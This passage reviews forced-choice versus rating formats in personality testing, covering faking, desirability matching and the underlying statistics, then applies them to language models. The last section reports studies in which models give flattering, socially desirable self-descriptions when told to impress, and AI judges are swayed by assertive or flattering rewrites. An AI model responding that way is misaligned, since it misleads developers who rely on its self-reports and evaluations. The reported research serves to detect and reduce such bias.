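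Reliability for a single trait reflects both the shape of a person's profile and its overall height. To isolate the height, Schulte and colleagues averaged each simulated person's traits and correlated the true averages with the estimated ones. When all the statements are positive, traditional scoring gives everyone the same average, so no correlation can be computed. The model did better, but with only positive statements the correlation never exceeded 0.85, even with 30 traits and high loadings. Tests that included negative statements produced higher correlations. Schulte and colleagues call the scores from the all-positive tests partially ipsative, because the model recovers only part of the difference between people like Ruth and Ben.

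Most of the level that the model recovered came from correlations between traits, and far less came from differences in loadings. When the simulated traits were uncorrelated, the model recovered people's averages poorly, and measuring more traits didn't help. Correlations can help because the differences between a person's traits may indicate their average. If calm people in the population tend to be high on most other traits, while careful people do not, then someone whose choices show much more calmness than carefulness is probably high overall. This guess is sensible, but it relies on patterns in other people and fails for anyone who doesn't fit them.

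These results make one of Brown and Maydeu-Olivares' claims look too strong. They applied the model to the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire, a test for sales and service jobs that measures 16 traits using only positively keyed statements, and argued that its scores were "free from the problems of ipsative data". Measuring 16 traits should reduce those problems considerably, but Schulte and colleagues still found them with 30 traits.

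Adding negative statements could help recover a person's absolute level, but when a pair mixes a positive and a negative statement, a job applicant can usually see which one looks better to an employer.

Evidence from real respondents is mixed. Schulte and colleagues list three studies in which forced-choice scores from the model correlated with ordinary ratings of the same traits at 0.62 to 0.79 on average. In another study, traditional scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with job performance, while the model's scores from the same questionnaire had an average correlation of zero. A single result like this could have many causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model simply extracts more information from the same answers. In their critical review, *Linear Factor Analytic Thurstonian Forced-Choice Models*, Jansen and Schulze (2023) conclude that the usual practice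 of presenting statements in blocks biases the results.

A model can fit people's choices well and still leave their overall level uncertain, since that level may have little effect on the choices. *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* (Tsaousis and Al-Owidha, 2024) describes a five-trait test for students, with 25 blocks of three statements. The model fitted the choices of 823 students adequately, but Tsaousis and Al-Owidha ask for further studies of the test's reliability and validity.

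### How much information a comparison carries

In a later paper, *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, Bürkner (2022) worked out mathematically why the level is so hard to recover. He used Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. Doubling the information halves the variance of the best possible estimate. For one pair of statements about two traits, the information is

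about the person's average level: (λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)

about the gap between the traits: (λ₁ + λ₂)² / (4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²))

These formulas describe an ideal test that reveals the exact difference in utility, so their results are upper limits. They give the following values for four kinds of pair.

| Loadings | Information about level | Information about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.89 |
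| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 3.56 | 0 |

About 89 pairs with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 provide as much information about a person's level as one pair with loadings of 0.8 and −0.8. But the pair with opposite keying provides no information about which trait is higher. Bürkner proved that, for tests that compare the traits evenly, the best design uses the highest loadings available and gives the two statements the same keying in half the pairs and opposite keying in the other half. In his example with five traits and 20 pairs, the standard error was about 0.37 for the best mixed design and about 0.73 for the best design with only positive statements. The positive-only design would need roughly four times as many pairs to match the mixed one.

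The third row of the table includes a statement with a loading of 0. Such a statement is unrelated to any trait the test measures, so its appeal doesn't change with the person's level, and it gives the other statement a fixed point of comparison. When all loadings must be positive, several of Bürkner's criteria favour such pairs, but he warns against relying on them. Test designers would have to find neutral statements that look as desirable as "I am careful over detail". People would also differ in how well the neutral statement described them, for reasons that the model ignores, so the fixed point would move from person to person.

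Bürkner also studied how much of this information remains when people only choose between two statements, without recording how much better one fits. By Bürkner's formula, a single choice keeps 64% of the information in the exact difference if the person is equally likely to choose either statement. It keeps only 7% if they are 99% likely to choose one of them, because their answer is almost certain in advance.

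Graded comparisons, such as preference scales from "A much better" to "B much better", keep more information about a person's absolute level than a simple choice between A and B. Bürkner estimated how much of this information each format keeps on average under fairly realistic conditions.

| Response format | Share of information kept |
|---|---|
| Choice between two statements | 13% |
| Ranking of three statements | 39% |
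| Graded comparison, 5 options | 65% |
| Graded comparison, 10 options | 85% |

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a graded format of this kind, with 30 pairs and seven options, to score language models.

Grading adds to the information a pair already contains. If the loadings are equal, the pair contains no information about the person's level, so ten response options reveal no more about it than two. Bürkner found that scores from tests with only positive statements stayed partially ipsative even with an infinitely fine scale. Schulte and colleagues note that grading also brings back a problem with ratings, since some people prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle.

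The remaining errors affect some people more than others. When a test measures few traits and uses only positive statements with similar loadings, people whose traits are all high or all low, often the applicants an employer most wants to identify, get estimates too close to the average.

Despite the less favorable results of earlier simulations, Bürkner concludes that a test with only positive statements can reach a reliability above 0.8 if it has 90 pairs, five response options and ten traits, some of them negatively correlated. The loadings also need to average 0.8 and differ by about 0.2 within each pair. He treats these figures as rough guidelines, but the required loadings are high, since the average in the NEO-PI-R was only 0.5. Schulte and colleagues point out that very high loadings usually require nearly identical statements, which cannot cover a broad trait such as carefulness.

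### Adding a few ratings

A test can also ask for some absolute judgments directly. When Ruth rates "I am careful over detail" from 1 to 5, the model compares the statement's utility with fixed cut-offs between the response options. If her carefulness rises by c, the expected utility rises by λc, and there is no second statement whose utility could rise too and cancel the increase.

Some older questionnaires combined the two formats. One version of the Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire had people rate every statement and also pick the most and least fitting in each group of four, and the publisher added the two scores together. In *Integration of the Forced-Choice Questionnaire and the Likert Scale*, Xiao, Liu and Li (2017) tested a design that needs fewer answers. They replaced some of the pairs in a forced-choice test with ratings of other statements, and fitted one model to all the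 answers. The table shows the reliabilities from simulations of 2,000 people each, for tests without oppositely keyed pairs.

| Test | No ratings | 20% ratings | 40% ratings | 60% ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 traits, 10 questions | 0.238 | 0.477 | 0.586 | 0.619 |
| 2 traits, 20 questions | 0.266 | 0.616 | 0.746 | 0.797 |
| 5 traits, 25 questions | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.611 | 0.659 |
| 5 traits, 50 questions | 0.634 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.799 |

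In the two-trait test, doubling the number of comparisons from 10 to 20 raised reliability by less than 0.03, while replacing two of the original 10 comparisons with ratings doubled reliability. The extra comparisons mostly measured the gap between the two traits again, whereas the ratings added information about the person's absolute level. Ratings helped less with five traits because comparisons alone were already more reliable.

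The ratings also made the model easier to fit. In the shortest two-trait test, 17 of 100 simulated datasets gave no usable solution without ratings, and 6 gave none with 20% ratings. The test without ratings did worse even though Xiao and colleagues gave the model the true values of two loadings, which it needed to fit such tests at all.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that 20% ratings are enough in most cases. That seems right for getting the model to work and for estimating most of its parameters, where further ratings added little. The exception was the loadings of the rated statements, which the model estimated more accurately with 40% ratings than with 20% in tests that were short, measured two traits or had no oppositely keyed pairs. The 20% figure is also less convincing for decisions about individuals, because none of the tests in the table reaches a reliability of 0.8 and the two-trait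 tests still improved clearly between 20% and 40%.

The simulated people also all used the same cut-off between, say, a 3 and a 4, and none of them tried to impress an employer. If Ben generously gives himself a high rating on every statement, the model may overestimate his trait levels, and the comparisons can do little to correct this because they contain little information about his absolute level. Xiao and colleagues therefore advise test designers to use ratings only for simple, objective statements that nobody gains much by exaggerating.

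## Whether forced choice resists faking

Suppose Ben applies for a job in a pharmacy, and the employer asks him to rate himself from 1 to 5 on statements about carefulness, sociability and calmness. He can give himself a 5 every time, because each rating is a separate judgment and a high one doesn't force him to lower another. He may end up with the same scores as Ruth. Psychologists call this faking, which means deliberately distorting answers to gain an advantage. Frick (2021), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, cites estimates that 14% to 40% of people fake when the stakes are high, with a consensus of around 25%.

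If a block asks Ben to rank three statements, he can't put them all first. Traditional scoring gives everyone the same total, so any points he gains for carefulness lower his score on another trait. The fixed total keeps him from faking a higher level across all the traits, but it also means the scores can't show his actual overall level.

An applicant can still move points towards the trait that matters most for the job. If a pharmacy wants careful staff, he can rank every statement about carefulness first. Faking is even easier when one statement clearly looks better than another, as with "I am hardworking" and "I often come to work late". Test designers try to prevent this by grouping statements that look equally good, which is called desirability matching. In *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend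 having at least 30 people rate how desirable each statement is on a five-point scale, then grouping statements whose averages differ by less than about 0.5.

Desirability also depends on the job. Frick cites an experiment in which people claimed to be more agreeable when they pretended to apply for a job as a nurse than as a manager. So a block whose statements are equally desirable for a manager may have an obvious best answer for a nurse.

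### How much scores rise

Most studies measure faking by the rise in average scores from an honest condition to one where people have a reason to impress. They express this rise, d, in standard deviations. If d is 0.5, the average person who fakes scores higher than about 69% of honest people.

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes situations, some real and some simulated. Overall, scores were only 0.06 higher when the stakes were high. Frick puts the usual rise on rating scales at 0.1 to 0.6. Cao and Drasgow also found that tests resisted faking better when the statements in a block were balanced in desirability, and that scores rose more on traits relevant to the job.

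There are two reasons to doubt that 0.06 is typical. First, the total score on a fully ipsative test is fixed, so the average rise over all traits can stay near zero even when applicants raise the one trait the employer cares about. Second, more than 120,000 people came from a single study of a US Army test. Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, point out that the supposedly honest group took this test alongside real selection tests, and nobody told them it was only for research. Both groups may have been trying to impress, which would make the difference between them small.

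Martínez and Salgado's own meta-analysis left out studies whose honest conditions were doubtful and covered 82 samples with 106,266 people. It also separated ipsative tests from quasi-ipsative ones. On a quasi-ipsative test, people's totals can differ, and a higher score on one trait doesn't necessarily mean a lower score on another. For instance, some blocks may include a statement that counts towards no trait, so people who choose it earn fewer points. The scores on a quasi-ipsative test still depend on each other to some extent.

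Martínez and Salgado conclude that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking best, especially for conscientiousness, the trait closest to carefulness. Their abstract gives a rise in scores of 0.49 for quasi-ipsative tests and 1.27 for ipsative ones. Those figures come from experiments in which the same people answered both honestly and as fakers. In the other kinds of study, the rise was larger for quasi-ipsative tests.

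| Rise in conscientiousness scores | Ipsative | Quasi-ipsative |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments, same people in both conditions | 1.27 (6 samples) | 0.49 (24 samples) |
| Experiments, different people in each condition | 0.20 (4 samples) | 0.64 (18 samples) |
| Real job applicants | 0.15 (5 samples) | 0.43 (9 samples) |

The figure of 1.27 is based on only 366 people, and the bottom row is more relevant to employers. The table therefore gives little reason to prefer quasi-ipsative tests in general as a defence against faking, though they may have other advantages.

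The figures in the table include a correction for measurement error. Without it, applicants' scores on the trait they are most likely to exaggerate rose by 0.35 on quasi-ipsative tests, compared with an average of 0.37 on rating scales in two earlier meta-analyses. These forced-choice tests therefore had almost no advantage on that trait. But the two figures come from different tests, jobs and applicants, and any of these differences could hide a real benefit or create a false one.

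*Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field* (Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem by including only studies that tested matched versions of both formats (the tests were matched, not the desirability of the statements). Scores rose by 0.41 on the forced-choice versions and 0.75 on the rating versions, so forced choice reduced inflation by about 45%. On traits that were desirable in the situation, which people had most reason to fake, the rises were 0.61 and 0.99, a reduction of about 38%. This is the fairest of the three comparisons, and it shows a useful reduction that still leaves a lot of faking.

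### Order and prediction

A rise in the average score doesn't always harm an employer. If every applicant's score goes up by 0.4, the same ten applicants still rank highest. The rise would matter to an employer who hires everyone above a pass mark based on honest scores, because more people would pass.

Scores can also become less accurate without rising on average. Suppose the statements in a block are so well matched in desirability that applicants who want to impress can't tell which to choose, and they pick at random. The average score stays the same, but their choices don't reflect their traits. Matching removes the reward for faking, but it doesn't guarantee that people will answer honestly.

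Researchers therefore also check whether faking changes how applicants rank, by correlating their honest scores with their faked ones. Frick found only two earlier studies of this kind on forced-choice tests. In one, forced choice and ratings were about equally vulnerable, and in the other, the ranking changed in both formats.

Employers mainly care whether the scores still predict outcomes such as job performance. Speer and colleagues found that the two formats predicted outcomes about equally well overall, and that forced choice did better when people had faked. Faking still distorted forced-choice scores somewhat, as their correlation with ratings was 0.73 when people answered both honestly and 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice test.

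### Blocks that were meant to match

The rise in a trait's average can't identify which blocks allowed it. The usual analysis also assumes that a person who fakes raises a trait by the same amount throughout the test. Frick's Faking Mixture Model drops this assumption and treats every block separately. On each block, a person either answers honestly or fakes, so the probability of seeing a particular ranking is

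P(ranking) = P(fake) · P(ranking if faking) + (1 − P(fake)) · P(ranking if honest)

The last term comes from a Thurstonian item response model fitted to the same people's honest answers, so it depends on their traits. But the probability of a ranking under faking depends only on the block, so a careful person and a careless one who both fake a block are equally likely to give any particular ranking.

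The probability of faking depends on the person and the block:

P(fake) = Φ(θ + α)

Here θ is the person's general tendency to fake, and α is the fakability of the block. Frick calculates α from how far fakers agree on the best ranking. A block of three statements has six possible rankings, and if p is the probability that a faker gives a particular one,

α = Φ⁻¹(Σ(p − 1/6)²)

The sum runs over all six rankings, and Φ⁻¹ converts it to the same scale as θ. If fakers choose all six equally often, the sum is 0 and the model predicts no faking. For a person with a θ of 1, the table shows what happens as fakers agree more on which ranking to choose.

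| Rankings that fakers choose, equally often | Sum | α | Probability that this person fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any four of the six | 0.08 | −1.38 | 35% |
| Any two | 0.33 | −0.43 | 72% |
| One | 0.83 | 0.97 | 98% |

The model thus assumes that people fake more when the best answer is clear. Frick acknowledges that people facing a well-matched block might instead look harder for small differences in desirability.

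She applied the model to 1,244 people who had taken a test with 20 blocks of three statements. They first answered honestly and later answered as if applying for a master's programme in psychology, with instructions describing the personality the university wanted. One group's test had the statements in every block matched for desirability, using ratings by 33 psychology students. In the other group's test, seven blocks had one statement replaced by a more desirable one. All seven were easier to fake than the matched versions, so matching made faking harder.

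But some of the matched blocks were also highly fakable. One block that the students' ratings had classed as neutral contained "I like to talk to strangers", "I have difficulty imagining things" and "I worry about things". Fakers generally put talking to strangers first, though they didn't agree on the order of the other two. In another block, they tended to put "I love big parties" last. Even in a block of intermediate fakability, fakers avoided the two rankings that put "I am often sad" first.

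Under the model, a participant with an average tendency to fake would have had an 83% chance of faking the least fakable matched block and a 98% chance of faking the most fakable one. These figures show how often people can fake when told to, and real applicants would probably fake less often.

Frick suggests two explanations for the failed matches. The students had rated general desirability, which may differ from what a psychology department wants. They had also rated the statements one at a time, while the participants saw three together and could make finer distinctions. The second explanation is Hsee's distinction between separate and joint evaluation. Absolute ratings of desirability don't fully predict which statement people will prefer when they compare them.

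Frick concludes that matching individual statements is necessary but not sufficient. She recommends also checking the finished blocks and replacing any statement that fakers consistently favour or avoid. Li used the same model in a later study, *Forced-choice personality measurement to reduce faking in personnel selection* (2024), and found that larger blocks may be harder to fake. The effect was stronger when people picked only the most and least fitting statements instead of ranking all of them.

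### The conflict over keying

The best way to recover a person's trait level is to include pairs that combine a positively keyed statement with a negatively keyed one. But these pairs are the hardest to match for desirability, because agreeing with a negatively keyed statement usually means admitting to less of a desirable trait.

In the earlier pair, "I am careful over detail" and "I prefer to work alone", Ruth would honestly choose the first statement. If the job involves serving customers, Ben can see that he should choose it too. Once everyone does this, the pair gives no information about either of them, although honest answers would have separated them almost perfectly.

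Bürkner calls this a paradox because a test designer must either include oppositely keyed pairs and risk useless answers, or leave them out and accept inaccurate levels. He sees two possible solutions. Designers could write oppositely keyed statements that look equally desirable, and he cites some early evidence for this approach. They could also use only positively keyed statements and meet the demanding conditions described earlier.

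Li and colleagues tested whether a compromise works with real people. They made four versions of a six-trait personality questionnaire, each arranging the same 60 statements into 20 blocks of three. The versions differed in how many blocks mixed positive and negative keying, and in how closely the statements matched in desirability, as rated by job applicants in an earlier study. Each participant took one version and also rated all 60 statements individually.

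In the first session, 2,147 people gave usable honest answers. Three months later, 1,177 of them returned for a second session. They named their dream job, explained why they wanted it, and then answered as if the test would decide who got a final interview.

| | Mixed blocks | Average desirability gap | Rise when faking | Honest–faked correlation, corrected | Honest–faked correlation, uncorrected | Correlation with ratings when honest, corrected |
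|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Version 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Version 3 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Version 4 | 12 | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Ratings | – | – | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.60 | – |

The desirability gap is the difference between the most and least desirable statements in a block, on a five-point scale. All results are averages over the six traits.

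Scores rose least on version 1, which had the closest matching. They rose more on version 4 than on ratings, with a large difference for conscientiousness (1.16 against 0.55). A badly matched block can be worse than separate ratings because putting a statement that looks good beside one that looks bad makes the contrast obvious. Forced choice without matching may encourage the faking it is supposed to prevent.

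Version 1's resistance to faking came with poorer measurement. Even when people answered honestly, its conscientiousness scores had a corrected correlation of only 0.59 with the ratings. Its six trait scores together explained an average of 11.7% of the variation in outcomes such as job satisfaction, burnout and pay, compared with 16.7% for version 4 and 18.1% for ratings. Part of the ratings' advantage probably arose because many outcomes were also measured with rating scales. For more objective outcomes, such as education and wages, ratings explained 8.5% of the variation and version 3 explained 9.9%.

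Li and colleagues see versions 2 and 3 as evidence that a compromise is possible, and they recommend mixed keying in no more than about 30% of blocks. They advise building these blocks first, while many statements are still available, and pairing moderately desirable statements with moderately undesirable ones.

The evidence for this compromise is stronger for average scores than for the order of applicants. Version 2 has mixed keying in exactly 30% of its blocks, and its corrected correlation between honest and faked scores was 0.72, the same as for ratings. Version 3 reached 0.79, but 65% of its blocks had mixed keying. The corrected figures estimate what the correlation would be if both tests measured without error, but an employer has to rank people by their actual scores. Without the correction, ratings preserved the order of applicants better than any forced-choice version did.

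The forced-choice versions did worse on uncorrected scores because they were less reliable, averaging between 0.69 and 0.73 in the honest session, compared with 0.84 for ratings. Li and colleagues argue that adding well-matched blocks could close this gap. They also suspect that ratings look more reliable than they are, because some people always choose the ends of a scale or tend to agree with everything. When they corrected for such habits, the reliability of the ratings fell to 0.70. This weakens the case for ratings, but it doesn't show that a forced-choice test of this length would rank applicants more accurately.

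### Whether the bias returns with the level

Bäckström and Björklund (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Why Forced-Choice and Likert Items Provide the Same Information on Personality*, arguing that if forced choice with mixed keying recovers the same traits as ratings, it probably recovers the same desirability bias. In ratings, people who describe themselves favourably on one trait often do so on others, which makes the traits look more closely related than they are. If forced-choice scores show the same inflated correlations, the format can't have removed the bias that causes them.

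To test how much the formats share, Bäckström and Björklund took people's existing ratings and simulated the choices they would have made. In each block, the simulation picked the statement a person had rated highest as most fitting and the one they had rated lowest as least fitting, breaking ties at random. For a questionnaire with neutrally worded statements, 20 blocks with mixed keying gave scores that correlated with the original ratings at 0.73 to 0.84, depending on the trait. With 1,000 blocks, far more than anyone could answer, the correlations reached 0.97 or 0.98.

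A small extension of the utility formula shows when the bias would return too. Let s be a person's tendency to favour flattering statements, and let w be how desirable a statement looks. The utility becomes

u = λη + ws + ε

and the expected difference between two equally popular statements is

(λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) + (w₁ − w₂)s

If the statements are equally desirable, w₁ equals w₂ and the bias cancels, so a pair that also has opposite loadings would recover a person's level without the bias. But if desirability always rises in proportion to the loading, so that w = kλ for some constant k, the utility is λ(η + ks) + ε. No arrangement of the statements could then distinguish a person who flatters themselves from someone whose traits are all higher by ks, and Bäckström and Björklund would be right.

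Their objection therefore depends on whether test designers can write statements whose desirability doesn't simply follow their keying. The simulation can't settle this because it derived every choice from a rating, so any bias was already in the ratings when the program compared them. Nobody had to choose between two statements, and nobody was trying to get a job. Bäckström and Björklund acknowledge that real choices might contain something extra but consider it unlikely to matter much, because earlier studies found strong correlations between the two formats.

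Even in their own results, the correlations between traits did not fully return. In a second questionnaire, with less neutral wording, the ten correlations averaged 0.34 for the ratings and 0.24 for the simulated choices, although the simulation used 1,000 blocks. All ten were lower in the choices.

Li and colleagues' experiment provides a better test because people actually made the choices and were told to fake. Faking raised scores by 0.47 on ratings and by 0.25 to 0.70 on the forced-choice versions. If the two formats always contained the same information, including the bias, each forced-choice version should have shown about the same inflation as ratings. The most useful comparison is between versions 3 and 4. When people answered honestly, both versions had a corrected correlation of 0.94 with the ratings, but faking raised scores by only 0.38 on version 3, which had closer matching,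 compared with 0.70 on version 4.

This answers the objection only for deliberate faking. People may also flatter themselves when they have nothing to gain. If they do so in both formats, this would help produce the high correlation between honest choices and honest ratings. Li and colleagues had no independent measure of personality, such as descriptions by friends or coworkers, that could separate this habit from real differences in traits.

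Bäckström and Björklund propose writing more neutral statements, so that describing oneself as outgoing looks no better than describing oneself as reserved. Such statements would reduce the bias in ratings and let designers match oppositely keyed pairs. However, they warn that a statement can lose its neutrality when people apply for a job. A preference for quiet evenings at home may look neutral in a survey, but an applicant for a customer service job might hesitate to admit it.

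## Flattering answers and misleading features when language models answer or judge

Researchers use ratings and comparisons with language models as well as with people. They give models personality questionnaires, in which a model describes itself or a character it plays, and they use models to judge other models' answers, which is cheaper than paying annotators. Forced choice reduces flattering self-descriptions in models, as it can in people. However, several studies have found that AI judges are easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score them one at a time.

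### Models that describe themselves

A language model's score on a personality questionnaire summarises how it responds to standard questions. The score can help a developer who wants a tutoring model to stay patient and orderly, even if it doesn't reflect anything like a human personality. But the answers may be too flattering. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* cites earlier evidence that models give more socially desirable answers when the context looks like an assessment.

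Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, who wrote that paper, tested whether forced choice prevents this. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were available in late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people, or personas, with known levels of agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. The prompts described these levels in words such as "extremely" or "a bit".

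Okada and colleagues built the forced-choice test by having GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 statements from 1 to 9. As a check, both models rated 100 trait words, and these ratings correlated with human ones at 0.95. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of statements about different traits, with an average desirability gap of 0.03 and a maximum of 0.18. For example, it paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure" (both 9.00), and "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) with "Dislike myself" (1.02).

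For every persona, each model rated the 60 statements one at a time from 1 to 7 and compared the 30 pairs on a seven-step scale. It did both tasks twice, first when told to be as honest as possible, meaning true to the assigned persona, and again when told to give a really good impression. The researchers estimated trait levels with item response models, using a Thurstonian model for the pairs, and measured how far each trait estimate moved in the desirable direction under the good-impression instruction compared with the honest one.

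Nine models and five traits give 45 possible shifts. All 45 were statistically significant with ratings, but only 4 were with forced choice. In the ratings, every model made its personas appear more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open, and less neurotic. These shifts were about as large as those of people told to fake their answers, although the human figures come from many different tests.

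The forced-choice scores often matched the assigned personas less closely than the ratings did. For most models, the forced-choice scores correlated with the assigned levels at 0.50 or more, which Okada and colleagues class as acceptable, but a correlation of 0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in those levels. The weaker match may be partly due to test length, because each persona gave 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Having half as many responses would also make the forced-choice scores noisier, so a shift of the same size would be less likely to reach significance. The researchers recommend ratings for checking how well a model plays a persona when nothing encourages it to make a good impression, and matched forced choice when something does.

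The list of pairs gives another reason for caution. The program had to give opposite keying to at least 40% of the pairs, and it did so for the minimum, 12 of the 30. All 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits on which a high score looks bad. If that trait is scored in reverse, as calmness, both statements in every pair have the same keying. As with Ruth and Ben, such pairs barely register a change that raises all the traits together, which is the kind of change the instruction to impress produced in the ratings.

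The shifts may therefore be small because neither statement in a pair looked better, so the models kept to their personas. Alternatively, the models may have answered as someone who was better on every trait, which this test would largely miss. Pairs with truly opposite keying could distinguish these explanations, but matching on desirability excludes most such pairs. The results are better evidence that forced choice preserves the relative levels of a persona's traits than that it measures their absolute levels.

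In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) had earlier asked six models about themselves, without assigning them personas. The models rated how well each of 120 statements described their nature as an AI, and also ranked the statements in blocks of three. The statements in a block differed in desirability by no more than two points on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than in the later study. Both formats gave high scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness and low scores for neuroticism. Conscientiousness and agreeableness scored almost the same in the ratings, but conscientiousness scored clearly higher in most models' rankings.

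Extraversion was much lower in the rankings, and Li, Shi and colleagues consider this closer to what the models are really like. But they scored the rankings by counting points, so extraversion may have looked low partly because conscientiousness was so high.

They also report that forced choice was more consistent than rating in five of the six models, with GPT-4o scoring 0.92 for forced choice and 0.73 for ratings. But these figures measure different things. The rating figure measures whether positively and negatively keyed statements about a trait lead to the same score. The forced-choice figure measures how often a model ranks two statements the same way when their order on the page changes, and it can't fall below 0.5. Still, Llama-3.1-8B's figure of 0.33 for ratings points to a real problem, because a model would get that figure by giving every statement about 6.3 out of 7, regardless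 of its content. A model can't give every statement the same high score when it has to rank them.

Li, Shi and colleagues also conclude that forced choice is less sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. But they varied the temperature only for the forced-choice test. They had no condition in which models tried to impress, so their study can't show how much forced choice reduces flattery.

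Without such pressure, the two formats can agree closely. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways of handling emotions or rated all three. Every significant relationship between a trait and a strategy had the same direction in both formats.

Forced choice can also produce noise. *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which models' survey answers looked increasingly random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. If a model answers at random, as some applicants do, a small shift in its scores means little unless the scores also recover the persona.

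### Models that judge answers

Irrelevant features of an answer can sway an AI judge. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges. They first recorded which of two answers each judge preferred in conversations from the MT-Bench benchmark. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and was told not to change the facts or correct any mistakes.

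The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers again, but their preference changed in only about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger judges were not consistently more resistant. Not every change was necessarily a mistake, since a few may have been reasonable if the rewriting made an answer clearer.

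To identify mistakes, Tripathi and colleagues used tasks with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only those rules. When both answers followed all the rules but differed in style, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. In another test, one answer followed every rule and the other broke at least one but sounded assertive. Direct comparisons became much worse at picking the better answer, especially when the assertive one broke only one or two rules, while separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

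This could affect public rankings of models. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose considerably in a ranking built from comparisons but moved much less in one built from scores.

Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) found that a language model judging the same two answers repeatedly could pick different winners. Two OpenAI models judged one pair of answers for each of 29 tasks, comparing the pair 50 times and scoring each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict, and on one task 56% did (a tie counted as a third possible verdict). The average scores of the two answers typically differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of differing verdicts to 2.8% and 7.9% for the two judges.

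Yagubyan concludes that comparisons can pick a winner when the difference is weak or nonexistent, but the evidence is stronger for weak differences. The significance test checked whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 tasks, so it would miss differences that favoured one model on some tasks and the other on the rest. Judging by the noise Yagubyan reports, averaging 50 scores per answer leaves a standard error of only about 0.12 points in the gap, so some of the gaps were probably real. A single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so scoring each answer once wouldn't have separated them reliably either.

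The answers were also deliberately close in quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs like these account for most of judges' measured inconsistency but often matter least for getting a ranking right. A developer who wants to know which of twenty models is best can tolerate a few near-random verdicts between almost equally good answers, but such verdicts are more of a problem for a developer who treats each one as a reliable training label.

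Other studies, including *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), have found absolute scoring less reliable than comparison for AI judges. Although comparing two answers can exaggerate a small difference between them, scoring them separately can hide a real one when the scores tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs in both formats. Separate scores from 0 to 100 tied on 59.8% of pairs, partly because the judge used only about 20 different values, while direct comparisons tied on 3.9%. Reference labels favoured one answer in 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, and GPT-5 identified that answer with 78.5% accuracy in direct comparisons.

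These ties matter to a developer who uses a judge to pick the better of two answers. A judge that gives both answers the same score can't pick the better one, even though it will rarely switch to the more assertive one. Landesberg found that separate scores achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick and comparisons achieved 61%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated the results.

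### When comparison protects against a misleading feature

In the questionnaires, comparison reduced the influence of something irrelevant, while in several of the tests with judges it increased it. The results are compatible because comparison protects only when the options match on the tempting feature. Let q be how good an answer is, f how much of a tempting feature it has, such as a confident tone, and w how much weight the judge gives that feature. The judge's impression of the answer, leaving out random noise, is

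q + wf

and a comparison between two answers depends on

(q₁ − q₂) + w(f₁ − f₂)

The second term is zero if both answers are equally confident, just as the bias cancels between statements matched on desirability. If only one answer is confident, the term remains and can outweigh a small difference in quality. Okada and colleagues paired statements that looked equally good, while Tripathi and colleagues deliberately made one answer more appealing. Li and colleagues found the same effect in people. In their experiment with dream jobs, scores rose more on the worst-matched forced-choice version than on ratings.

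The formula doesn't explain why the rewriting had less effect on separate scores, since subtracting one score from the other leaves the same two terms. One possible reason is rounding. Suppose a judge's impression of an accurate answer is 6.2 and its impression of a flawed one is 5.8, and rewriting the flawed answer in a confident tone adds 0.6. A direct comparison now favours the flawed answer, by 6.4 to 6.2. If the judge gives whole-number scores, both answers round to 6 before and after the rewriting, so they stay tied and the accurate answer never scores higher. Rounding can't be the full explanation, because Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, which allows values between whole numbers.

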